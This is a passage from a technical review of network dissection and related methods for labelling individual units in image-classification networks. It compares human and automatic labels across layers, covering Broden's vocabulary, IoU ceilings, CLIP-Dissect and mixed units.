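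The dummy's lead over the best system on the CLIP measure also shrinks in later blocks, from 0.029 in the first to zero in the fourth. On BERTScore, the dummy scores below the best system in the fourth block, while its lead on MPNet stays about the same throughout. People may describe late units more specifically and agree on them more, so that a vague word no longer has an advantage. Or the systems may write better labels for late units, which would produce the same pattern even if the human descriptions didn't change.

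### Naming the units of an image generator

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) provides a better measure of naming agreement because it had more people name each unit and asked for shorter answers. It studied a generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to produce images, which here were pictures of living rooms. Workers saw the top images for each of the 512 units in the network's fourth layer and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. Between five and nine people named each unit, giving 3,728 labels in total. For 201 units, or 39 per cent, at least half of the labels were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

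This test is fairly lenient, since a unit can pass with a Simpson's index of only about 0.2. Even so, 311 units failed, in a layer with many units for objects and object parts (65 of the 512 match sofas). Some of the failed units may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no single word would fit, however rich the vocabulary.

The word "wicker" shows that people can converge on a name for a woven surface, but not how often they do. The naming study can't compare textures with objects because it covered only the fourth layer, while units for materials, edges and colours dominate from the tenth layer onwards, nearer the finished image. Repeating the study on those later layers would have tested the view directly.

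The study does test whether differences in naming lead raters to reject a label. Other workers judged the labels, and most raters accepted the human label for each of the 201 units, including any that nearly half the namers had labeled differently. An automatic method related to Network Dissection had confident labels for 154 of these units. In 50 cases its label differed from the human one, such as "painting" where people wrote "picture". Most raters accepted all but five of the 154 automatic labels, so for at least 45 units, most raters accepted two different words.

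Raters can accept a label even when they would have chosen a different word, at least for units that people already name fairly consistently. This makes differences in vocabulary a less likely explanation for the low votes that automatic texture labels receive. If raters can accept both "painting" and "picture", they could presumably accept both "mesh" and "grid", so a texture label they reject is more likely to be wrong than unfamiliar. However, the evidence comes mostly from objects, and raters may be less tolerant of near-synonyms for textures, since "woven" and "chequered" can describe different patterns.

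People agreed on a name for each of the other 47 units, but automatic labeling produced no confident label for them. One of these units responds to letterboxing, the white bars above and below some pictures. People named this unit consistently, although letterboxing is an abstract shape rather than an object.

### Radiologists and a technical vocabulary

If missing words cause the disagreement, a specialist vocabulary should reduce it. Radiologists have one for mammograms, the BI-RADS lexicon, which standardises the terms for masses, calcium deposits and other features of breast tissue. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist to describe units from four networks trained to detect cancer, then compared the descriptions of 134 units with the lexicon.

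The experts had short phrases for patterns that other people could describe only at length. They labelled one unit "masses with spiculated edge" (an edge with fine spikes radiating from it), another "architectural distortion", and a third "fatty breast texture". Many units matched a single entry in the lexicon, but some had no clear connection with breast cancer. Others responded to mixtures, such as masses together with calcium deposits, and a larger vocabulary doesn't make these easier to name in one word.

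A follow-up paper, *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), selected the 60 units that most often influenced the decisions of a ResNet-152. A radiologist and a medical physicist described the units, and at least one of them named a recognisable medical feature in 45. Neither paper reports how often the experts chose the same term, so they may have used the same words for all 45 units, or each may have named units that the other left blank.

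*DeepMiner* also checks the experts' phrases indirectly, by comparing them with the radiologists' reports that came with the mammograms. It measures the average similarity of the words, where 1 means identical. The phrase for the most influential unit scored 0.627 on average, and the phrases for the top eight units scored 0.533. Mammogram reports use many of the same words whatever they describe, so even a mismatched report would probably score well above zero. The paper doesn't give a score for mismatched reports, so 0.627 could reflect close agreement or merely a shared subject.

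Both studies examined only layers at or near the end of their networks, because the researchers expected units there to fit medical categories best. Radiologists' terms for edges and tissue textures show that a profession can fill gaps in ordinary English, but the studies don't show whether such terms also make people's descriptions agree. To test this, researchers would need to give the same units to people without medical training and compare how consistently they and radiologists name them.

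## The view that the label list and the score create the gap

Network Dissection can only give a unit a label from Broden, and it chooses among those labels by IoU. A unit can therefore respond consistently to one texture and still get a bad label, either because Broden has no word for the texture or because IoU ranks a wrong word above the right one. On this view, the 17-point gap between automatic labels for textures and for objects comes from the method, not the units. The evidence supports this for much of the gap. Broden's list seems to cause most of the problems with texture labels, while the score mainly affects colour labels.

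### What Broden contains

Zhou and colleagues built Broden by merging five collections of images that people had already labelled. They then automatically labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Images per concept (average) | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 | an outlined region |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Part | 234 | 854 | an outlined region |
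| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | an outlined region |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels |

(The categories add up to more than Broden's 1,197 concepts, apparently because some words belong to several. "Mountain", for example, is both an object and a scene.)

The 47 textures include "striped", "chequered" and "dotted", but the list has no labels for the direction, spacing or contrast of the stripes. Early units often differ in these respects. Every concept in Broden must also correspond to an English word, which excludes patterns that take a sentence to describe, such as fine detail giving way to coarse detail. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set" and that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly.

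The listing that MIT CSAIL published for AlexNet's first layer shows how such units are labelled. It covers a network trained on ImageNet, not the one whose labels people rated, so it is only a guide to the rated labels. Of the layer's 96 units, 81 have texture labels, but these use just 13 different words. Nineteen units are labelled "chequered", and another 26 are labelled "striped", "banded" or "lined". None of these words distinguishes a unit that responds to horizontal lines from one that responds to vertical lines. Only six of the 81 texture labels pass the 0.04 cut-off, compared with six of the ten colour labels.

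A perfectly regular unit could still score this low. Suppose a unit responds to every horizontal edge and to nothing else. Striped, banded, lined, chequered, meshed and several other surfaces all contain horizontal edges. If the unit's activity on the texture images is split evenly between ten textures, a texture of average size gets an IoU of about 0.02, which is also the score of 52 of the 81 texture labels in the listing. Small differences between the ten scores then decide the unit's label. If that label is "chequered", a rater shown 15 patches of horizontal edges would have good reason to reject it, whereas a person describing the patches in their own words could write "horizontal lines".

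Concepts missing from the label list also affect late layers. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, but Broden has no label for white ellipsoids. Missing concepts can explain why textures do worse than objects only if the list is poorer for textures. The number of texture words doesn't show that it is, since 47 words could cover the common textures well. The heavy reuse of a few words in the first layer is better evidence.

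Materials, like textures, are properties of surfaces, but Broden's material labels outline specific regions. The dataset also has about twelve times as many images per material as per texture. Raters accepted 76 per cent of the automatic labels for material units and 48 per cent for texture units, although they accepted human labels at about the same rate for both. So automatic labels can work for surfaces when the marked examples are plentiful and precise. But there were only 21 material units, and 17 of them were in the last two convolutional layers.

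### The ceiling on IoU

The score has a problem of its own, which follows from the 0.5 per cent threshold. Let f be the share of pixels where a unit is active, s the share that a concept covers, and p the fraction of the active region that lies inside the concept. The two regions share pf of the pixels and together cover f + s − pf, so

IoU = pf / (f + s − pf).

When a concept covers more of the images than the unit's active region does, the score is highest if all the activity falls inside the concept (p = 1). This maximum score is f/s, or 0.005/s, however well the unit detects the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, the maximum is below 0.04, so no unit can count as a detector for it.

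The score is also capped for very rare concepts, because the active region is much larger than the concept. The highest possible score is s/0.005, where s is the fraction of pixels the concept covers, so it falls below 0.04 when the concept covers less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels. The cap is highest for concepts that cover about 0.5 per cent.

Suppose a unit responds only to a colour that covers 20 per cent of all pixels. Some of its activity falls on images of one texture and one scene, because those images contain a lot of that colour. If all textures were equally common, all scenes were equally common, and each image had one label, each of the 47 textures would cover 2.1 per cent of the pixels in the texture images, and each of the 468 scenes would cover 0.21 per cent of the pixels in the scene images. The table gives the results per million pixels, assuming the unit is active on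 5,000 of them.

| Concept | Marked pixels | Share of activity inside | Shared pixels | Covered together | IoU | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 200,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 200,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| The texture | 21,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 24,000 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
| The scene | 2,100 | 5% | 250 | 6,850 | 0.036 | 0.42 |

The colour describes the unit perfectly but ranks last. The method labels the unit with the texture, and would do so even if only 20 per cent of the unit's activity fell within the texture. A lower cut-off would not help, because the method would still pick the label with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues point out that IoU is comparable across networks, but choosing the top-ranked label also requires IoU to be comparable across categories. It isn't, because the maximum possible score differs between categories.

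The example assumes that the unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels in each set of images. This is true for colours, because every image in Broden has colour labels, but the method computes texture scores only on texture images and scene scores only on scene images. If the unit were active on 2 per cent of the pixels in the texture images, the texture would score 0.24 instead of 0.083. If it were active on 0.1 per cent of the pixels in both the texture and the scene images, the texture would score 0.019 and the scene 0.016, so the colour would rank first. Photographs of textures contain many repeated edges, so edge units are probably more active on them than on ordinary photographs, but some colour units may be less active.

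The calculation also assumes that enlarging the activation map leaves the active share at 0.5 per cent, but the share can grow or shrink slightly, depending on how sharply activation falls off around its peaks. This matters more in the fifth layer, where the grid is much coarser than in the first.

### How common the colours are

Whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on how much of Broden each colour covers, which neither paper on Network Dissection reports. If every pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, each colour covers 9.1 per cent of the pixels on average. At that share, a perfect colour detector scores 0.055, barely above the cut-off.

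The published scores give rough upper limits on the share of pixels that individual colours cover. IoU can't exceed 0.005/s, where s is the colour's share of the pixels, so a score of 0.11 for a red unit means that red covers at most about 5 per cent. The best yellow unit in the ImageNet network's first layer scores 0.07, so yellow covers at most about 8 per cent. MIT CSAIL has a second listing, for a first layer with 96 units, in which an orange unit also scores 0.07, so the same limit applies to orange. A blue and a purple unit in that listing score 0.06 each, so those colours each cover at most about 9 per cent.

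Together, those five colours therefore cover no more than about 38 per cent of the pixels. The other six (black, white, grey, brown, green and pink) must cover at least 61 per cent. If pink is rare, the remaining five average about 12 per cent each, close to the point where even a perfect detector fails. Their real average is probably higher, because the limits for the first five colours were calculated as if the listed units were perfect detectors.

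The colours that pass the cut-off fit this estimate. They are red, yellow, purple and blue in the first listing and red, blue, orange and purple in the second. White scores at most 0.03 in either listing, and black at most 0.02. In the third layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, MIT CSAIL lists red and blue units above the cut-off and green at 0.03. But a low score doesn't prove that a good detector has reached the ceiling. MIT CSAIL also lists a pink unit at 0.03 in the fifth layer of a scene network, and pink is presumably too rare for the ceiling to explain its score.

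The ceiling does not explain the low scores for textures, however. The highest texture score in the ImageNet network's first layer is 0.11, less than half the ceiling of 0.24 for an average texture. The method also does not always give textures low scores. In the fifth layer of a network trained to predict sounds, MIT CSAIL lists 48 of 256 units above the cut-off, and 37 of those 48 have texture labels.

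### Colour units with texture labels

The ceiling could still affect the votes on textures, depending on how the researchers sorted the rated units into types. If they used the algorithm's labels, a green unit labelled "chequered" would count as a texture unit with a bad label, and the ceiling would make textures look harder to label than they are. If they used people's phrases, the same unit would count as a colour unit, and the algorithm's bad label would lower the score for colours.

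The listings suggest that the types came from people's phrases, at least in the first layer. The ratings for that layer include 36 colour units, while the two listed first layers have 10 and 13 colour labels among 96 units each. Training on scenes is unlikely to have tripled the number of colour units, since the 2014 study found fewer units for simple elements and colours in the scene network than in the object network. If the algorithm had assigned the types, the rated layer should have been full of texture units.

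On this view, the ceiling helps explain the poor automatic labels for colours. In the first layer, raters accepted the human phrase for 33 of the 36 colour units but the automatic label for only 16, so at least 17 units had a good human phrase and a bad automatic label. Many of these units may have responded to common colours but been given the name of a texture or a scene. "Ball pit", the label of four units in the ImageNet network's first layer, is probably an error of this kind, because a ball pit is full of bright colours and an 18-pixel patch can't show much besides colour. The papers don't list which labels raters rejected, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

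If people's phrases set the types, the texture row contains units that people described as textures, and a ceiling on colour scores does not lower the scores of those units. Concepts missing from the label list are a better explanation for their low scores. Broden, for example, has no label for horizontal lines but does have one for crosswalks, which consist largely of painted stripes. That would explain why Network Dissection called one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" instead of "horizontal lines".

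Object labels can reach high IoUs, which may add to the problem in late layers. Zhou and colleagues report IoUs above 0.25 for bus and airplane units in two deeper networks, ResNet and DenseNet, and a car unit in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet has an IoU of 0.19. If a unit responds to a texture that mostly occurs on one kind of object, the object label can easily get a higher IoU than the texture label.

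### Combining labels into formulas

Combining existing labels can enlarge the list without marking more images. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Each formula marks a region, as a single concept does, so it can be scored with IoU. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" marks all water and river pixels that aren't blue.

There are far too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each stage. They score the single concepts and keep the best ten. They then combine each of those with further concepts, score the results and keep the best ten. They repeat this until the formulas reach a set length. With a maximum length of one, the method is the same as Network Dissection.

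They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 per cent. Longer formulas brought little further improvement. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the short ones. But formulas can also correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that adds pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields scores 0.17, and shows that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

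Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 40 responded to at least some unrelated things and 88 responded to a meaningful combination. Of those 88, 50 had formulas made up of related words, such as different kinds of towers, and 10 responded to a narrower version of a Broden concept. For the remaining 28, the words seemed unrelated, although the images had something in common. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the unit responded to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

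These 28 units are the most direct evidence that missing words produce bad labels. They make up 22 per cent of the sample, even though the sample comes from a late layer, where Broden's many object labels ought to help most. Vertical rails are a simple pattern of parallel lines, the kind of feature that texture labels leave out. But the evidence depends on two researchers' judgement of what the images had in common, and a person looking for a common theme may find one where there is none.

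The experiment covers only the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't show whether formulas would improve the labels of early units. Its list is also narrower than Network Dissection's, with 1,105 concepts for scenes, objects, parts and colours but none for textures. Formulas can only combine the concepts on this list, so they can't express a direction or a spacing unless some object happens to have it.

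Later versions change the search or the part of the activation that they explain. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the earlier formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, so they sort activations into several ranges and find formulas for each. A wider range also raises the highest possible IoU. If a range covers 10 per cent of the pixels, a perfect formula for a colour that covers 20 per cent can score 0.5 instead of 0.025.

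Beam search can discard a concept early that belongs in the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a method that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. This rules out a poor search as the reason for a bad label, but the formula can still only use concepts on the list. Other researchers have added relations between concepts, such as relative position. Compositional Explanations still needs images with marked regions, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, so someone has to mark vertical rails, or write a program that finds them, before a formula can include them. Systems such as CLIP-Dissect match units to words without marked regions.

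### Studies that left textures out

Like Mu and Andreas, Bau and colleagues dropped textures in the 2020 version of Network Dissection. The segmentation model they used can outline 335 kinds of object, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no textures. To find units that specialise in parts of objects, they divided each object into a top, bottom, left and right half, which produced 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

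They used this list on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on scenes. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of different concepts, not units. The rise in objects confirms that object detectors become more varied towards the output, but the figures can't show whether texture units become rarer, because a texture unit could only receive the name of something else or no label.

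The newer version is fairer to colours because it keeps the top 1 per cent of activations, which doubles the maximum score for common concepts. A perfect detector for a colour that covers 20 per cent of the pixels now scores 0.05 and passes. The last layer's matches include eight of the eleven colours. The higher maximum may have contributed, but the network and the images were also different, so the comparison with AlexNet doesn't isolate its effect.

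The segmentation model also adds errors. Its average IoU against human annotations was 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. A unit that detected an object perfectly would score lower wherever the model had outlined the object wrongly.

Removing textures from the list avoids bad texture labels but doesn't show whether better labels were possible. A fairer test would add labels for direction, spacing and contrast, which a program can measure in any image, much as Zhou and colleagues used a program to label colours. Raters could then vote on the old and new labels for the same units. If the list causes the gap between textures and objects, the new labels should close most of it.

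### Phrases that people wrote freely

A poor label list can't explain why raters rejected phrases that people had written in their own words, because the writers could have mentioned direction, spacing or anything else they saw. For instance, Broden's label list can't explain why the human labels for first-layer textures were weaker.

The objection is sound, but it applies to a small effect. Raters accepted human labels for textures almost as often as for objects. The gap was about 3 points with human labels, compared with 17 with automatic ones. The earlier screening of the human phrases makes the 3-point figure uncertain, but it can't explain the result in the fifth layer, where people found acceptable phrases for many of the texture units that Network Dissection labelled badly.

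## The view that middle layers, not early ones, are hard to label

If Broden's list caused most of the bad texture labels, a much longer list should improve the labels in early layers. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) chose labels from 20,000 English words, and raters liked the labels for the first layer best and those for the middle layers least. In AlexNet, by contrast, the automatic labels did worst in the first layer. One explanation for the low ratings in the middle layers is that these layers contain many mixed units, which respond to several unrelated features, so no single word fits them. However, only one of the two networks that Oikarinen and Weng tested shows a clear drop in the middle layers, and a later system that writes phrases instead of words got some of its best ratings in those layers.

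### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training makes an image's vector similar to its caption's. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image, without anyone marking where the thing appears. CLIP-Dissect uses these estimates in three steps.

1. It runs a set of probe images and the 20,000 most common English words through CLIP, and multiplies each image's vector by each word's vector. This gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each word. From each row it calculates p(t | x), the probability that word t describes image x.
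2. It runs the same images through the network under study and records one number per image for each unit, the mean of the unit's activations over all positions.
3. For each unit it takes the 100 images with the highest mean activation and gives every word the score

   S(t) = Σ log(1 + q(x)[p(t | x) − 1]) − log p(t)

Here q(x) is the assumed probability that image x is a true example of what the unit responds to, and it falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. As in MILAN, the last term penalises generic words. Here p(t) measures how well the word fits, on average, the top images of all units in the layer. The word with the highest score becomes the label.

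For the ratings, the probe images were Broden's images and the validation images of ImageNet.

Oikarinen and Weng tested how the word list affects the labels given to the output units of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each of these units stands for one class, so the class name is the correct label. With the same probe images, replacing Broden's words with the 20,000-word list raised the average MPNet similarity between the chosen label and the class name from 0.42 to 0.53. The longer list helps for output units, but nearly all of them stand for objects, so the test doesn't show how much it helps for textures.

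### Two rounds of ratings

In the first round, two evaluators judged the labels of 50 randomly chosen units at each of five depths in two networks, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked at each unit's top ten images and answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether the label matched. In the second round, three Mechanical Turk workers rated each unit on a scale from 1 to 5, for up to 200 units at each depth.

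Like ResNet-152, both networks have a first layer followed by four blocks of layers. The ratings cover the first layer and the end of each block.

| | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, convolutional layers so far | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
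| ResNet-50, convolutional layers so far | 1 | 10 | 22 | 40 | 49 |
| ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the earliest and latest layers are the easiest to interpret. The claim about the earliest layers is well supported, since the first layer scores highest in all four sets of ratings.

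The dip in the middle is convincing only for ResNet-18, where block 3 scored by far the lowest in both rounds. In ResNet-50, the two evaluators rated block 2 lowest and the crowd rated block 3 lowest. The crowd's ratings for the four blocks ranged only from 3.38 to 3.50. The paper gives no margins of error, but in a later study by the same research group, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2. At that spread, the margin of error for the difference between two blocks is at least 0.13, so the rise from block 3 to block 4 could be due to chance. For ResNet-50, a drop after the first layer followed by a roughly flat line fits the crowd's ratings as well as a dip does.

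The two rounds are also not independent, because the crowd rated every unit the evaluators had rated, plus others. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4 per cent of units and opposite answers ("yes" and "no") for only 2.4 per cent.

As a check, the crowd also rated words picked at random from the list, for ten units at each depth. These averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for the real labels. CLIP-Dissect's advantage over random words is therefore about one point, and the drop from the first layer to block 3 of ResNet-50 is half of that. Oikarinen and Weng say the random score is higher than they expected and attribute it to noise. They don't report it by layer, so raters may have been more lenient about some layers than others.

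### Why AlexNet's first layer did worst

The AlexNet and CLIP-Dissect ratings differ in several ways, any of which could explain why the first layer ranked last in the former and first in the latter.

The word list is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. It is about 17 times as long as Broden's and includes colour words, such as "magenta", that Broden lacks. But single words can't express most of the directions and spacings that Broden also lacks, so if the longer list made the difference, it didn't do so by supplying labels for them.

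Another difference is that AlexNet's raters saw highlighted patches, whereas CLIP-Dissect's raters saw whole images with nothing highlighted. A first-layer unit in a ResNet covers only 7 by 7 pixels at a time, and a patch that small would be nearly meaningless. But CLIP-Dissect ranks images by mean activation, which is highest when the pattern fills the picture. For a unit that responds to red, the rater sees ten largely red pictures and can confirm the label "red" at a glance. Broden makes this even easier because it contains several thousand photographs of surfaces that fill the frame.

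Showing whole images makes it harder to label a unit that responds to a small detail. For example, a unit in block 3 of ResNet-50 seems to respond to animals' ears, but ten unmarked photographs of animals give a rater or CLIP little basis for choosing "ears" over "animals". Units that respond to such details should be most common in the middle of a network, after those for colours and edges but before those for whole objects and scenes. So some of the dip could come from the way the images were shown and the words chosen, even if the middle units respond to clear features.

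The networks and the samples differ too. The ResNets are much deeper than AlexNet, and block 1 of ResNet-50 ends after ten convolutional layers, twice as many as AlexNet has in total. Training on scenes can't explain the contrast, because ResNet-18 was also trained on scenes. The AlexNet raters voted only on units for which people had already found an acceptable phrase, while Oikarinen and Weng drew units at random, so their sample could include units that respond to nothing people can describe.

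The most important limitation for textures is that the new ratings aren't split by type of unit, so the high score in the first layer could come mainly from colour units. Suppose half of ResNet-50's first-layer units respond to colours and their labels average 0.95. The other half would then average 0.68, about the same as block 1. So although the first layer got good automatic labels overall, its texture units may not have.

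### "Zebra" for stripes

Oikarinen and Weng also publish examples of low-level units that CLIP-Dissect labels badly. In the first layer of ResNet-152, it gives the label "zebra" to a unit that probably responds to stripes and "underwater" to one that probably responds to blue. The people who described the second unit for MILAN's training data made the same mistake. A third unit responds to white backgrounds, which its label misses completely. In block 1 of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labels four units "snorkeling", and MILAN's descriptions of them mention blue or green objects or an underwater setting.

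These errors have two causes that reinforce each other. The method reduces a unit's activation map to its mean and compares words with the whole image, so it loses the location of the activity. Low-level features also tend to occur with particular objects. If stripes appear mostly on zebras in the top images, "stripes" and "zebra" fit the same images, and only the location of the activity could show which label is right. A white background is the extreme case, since the unit is active everywhere except on the object that a caption would name.

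The score then tends to favour the object. Suppose 40 of a unit's 100 top images show zebras and 60 show other striped things. CLIP gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 for the zebra pictures and practically 0 for the rest, and gives "stripes" 0.05 for all 100. Using q = 0.98 throughout and leaving out the last term, the scores are

zebra: 40 × log(0.902) + 60 × log(0.02) = −239

stripes: 100 × log(0.069) = −267

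"Zebra" gets the highest score although it is wrong for most of the images. The factor q limits how much any one image can lower a word's score, so a word that fits some images very well can outscore a word that fits all of them moderately well. The probabilities are invented, but captions usually name the animal rather than its pattern, so CLIP probably has a similar bias. The last term adds to the bias in early layers. If many units in a layer respond to stripes, "stripes" fits the average unit well, and this term lowers its score.

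The reliance on resemblance also has benefits. CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 output units for dog breeds even when the probe images included no dogs, because the breed name fitted the closest images available. Resemblance can let a method infer a heron from pictures of dolphins, but it can also lead the method to infer snorkelling from the colour of water.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, tackle the problem of correlated objects directly. For each top image they find a similar image that activates the unit less than average. If v⁺ and v⁻ are the CLIP vectors of the two images, scaled to length 1, they compute

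v = v⁺ − γ (v⁺ · v⁻) v⁻

With γ = 1, this removes the part of the first vector that points in the direction of the second. The new method then averages the results, giving more weight to strongly activating images, and selects the word whose vector best fits the average. For one unit whose top images nearly all show spiders, other methods gave the label "spider" or "garden spider". The comparison images contained insects and spiders but no webs, and the new method gave the label "spider web", which activated the unit much more strongly.

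For a stripe unit, the comparison images might show horses on grassland, and subtracting them should favour "stripes" over "animal". But "zebra" might still rank above "stripes", since stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse. Bouanani and colleagues don't test this case in their main experiments, which use only units after the fourth block of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and features from the last layers of CLIP. Subtraction can also remove too much, as when an elephant unit got the label "elephant tree", the name of a plant, after the comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat.

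### Mixed units

Researchers most often attribute the dip to mixed units, which respond to several different things. Mu and Andreas judged almost a third of the late units they inspected to be at least partly mixed. A label for such a unit either names one of those things and misses the rest, or is too general to be informative.

A network can gain from mixing features in a unit because a layer can then represent more features than it has units. Suppose two units represent dogs, stripes and cars. Unit 1 is active for dogs and cars, and unit 2 for stripes and cars. The next layer can distinguish all three because unit 1 alone means a dog, unit 2 alone means stripes, and both together mean a car. The code fails if a dog and stripes appear at the same position, so it works best for features that rarely occur together. Someone who looks at unit 1's top images sees dogs and cars and finds no single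 word that covers both, although the layer as a whole represents each distinctly.

By this argument, early layers need units for only a few simple features, such as colours and edges. These occur in almost every image, so mixing them in one unit would often cause interference. At the output, training forces each unit to represent one class. The middle layers have neither constraint, and they may have to represent thousands of textures, shapes and object parts. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* likewise describes many units in intermediate layers as mixed.

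This is plausible, but testing it requires a count of mixed units by layer, which the ratings don't provide. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 22 per cent of the units in ResNet-50 and 30 per cent in ResNet-18 have no simple description, but they don't break the estimate down by layer. They count a unit in this group if its best score falls below a cut-off, which they set so that units above it would get an average rating of 0.75 from the two evaluators. A higher target would have classed more units as uninterpretable. The units below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, so the evaluators accepted many of their labels at least in part.

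Some indirect evidence comes from Oikarinen and Weng, who looked at images sampled from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of a unit's range. Labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent well, but images further down often showed quite different things. Colour units stayed consistent further down than units for higher-level concepts. We would expect this if early units are less mixed, but Oikarinen and Weng point out that the probe images would also produce this pattern. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 for each class, so a perfect detector for one class runs out of examples within the top 0.1 per cent. A red detector doesn't, because red appears in many more images.

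It can also be hard to tell whether a unit is mixed. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports a late unit in a vision transformer, a type of network without convolutions, that responds almost equally to generated pictures of killer whales and of figs. The unit may respond to two unrelated things, or it may respond to smooth dark shapes. If it responds to smooth dark shapes, it isn't mixed, and it is hard to label because object names are the wrong kind of label.

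### Mixing units on purpose

Bau and colleagues ran an experiment for their 2017 paper on Network Dissection that shows what mixing does to labels. They took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation. If a is the list of 256 activations at one position, the rotated list is

a′ = Qa, where QᵀQ = I.

Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by Qᵀ restores the original activations, and it keeps all distances between activation patterns. After the rotation, Network Dissection found 80 per cent fewer distinct detectors. It should have found about as many as before if single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

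The units of a trained network match nameable concepts far better than random directions do. Mixing the units heavily makes them hard to label, even when the layer contains exactly the same information. A layer's units can therefore be hard to label even when nothing the layer represents is hard to describe.

The experiment provides much less evidence about middle layers. It covers only the last convolutional layer of one small network, so we can't infer from it how mixed the units in the third or fourth layer are. The rotation is also more extreme than the mixing likely to occur in a trained network. In a random rotation of 256 units, a typical weight is 1/16, so each new unit contains a little of every original unit, whereas a mixed unit in a trained network might combine two or three features. The count also leaves out any rotated unit that responded to something Broden doesn't include.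 Although the original units were easier to label than random directions, a carefully chosen set of directions could be easier to label than either.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations a from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which must be zero for any given input. A standard version minimises

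‖a − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the example with dogs, stripes and cars, this method could split the two units into three features, each active for only one of the three.

Comparing a layer's units with features that an autoencoder extracts from that layer would directly test the mixed-unit explanation. If mixing causes the dip in the middle layers, the features there should get much better labels than the units, while the improvement in the first layer should be small. If the middle-layer features do no better, those layers must be hard to label for another reason. The comparison has to use the same labelling method, raters and layers for units and features.

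Bouanani and colleagues labelled both units and autoencoder features, but their comparison doesn't settle the matter. They generated pictures of each label and measured the activation these produced, as a share of the highest activation on real images. With CLIP-Dissect's labels, the average was 31 per cent for units in ResNet-50 and 36 per cent for units in ResNet-101. It was 53 per cent for features from an autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, but 33 per cent, about the same as for the units, for features from the standard type. The features came from CLIP and the units from the ResNets, so the networks differed as well as the methods. All of the units and features came from late layers, so the comparison doesn't test the dip in the middle layers.

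### Phrases instead of single words

A label of several words can cover more of what a unit does. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduced Describe-and-Dissect, a system that writes such labels. It crops the regions where a unit is most active, adds the crops to the image collection and has a captioning model describe the images that activate the unit most strongly. The language model GPT-3.5 then summarises the captions in five candidate phrases of up to five words each. An image generator draws ten pictures for each phrase, and the system picks a phrase based on how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the images that were captioned.

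The paper reports two ratings per unit, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 50 units in each block of ResNet-50. A separate test left out units that the raters considered uninterpretable. Neither test included the first layer.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled units, first candidate | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| All sampled units, final label | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 |
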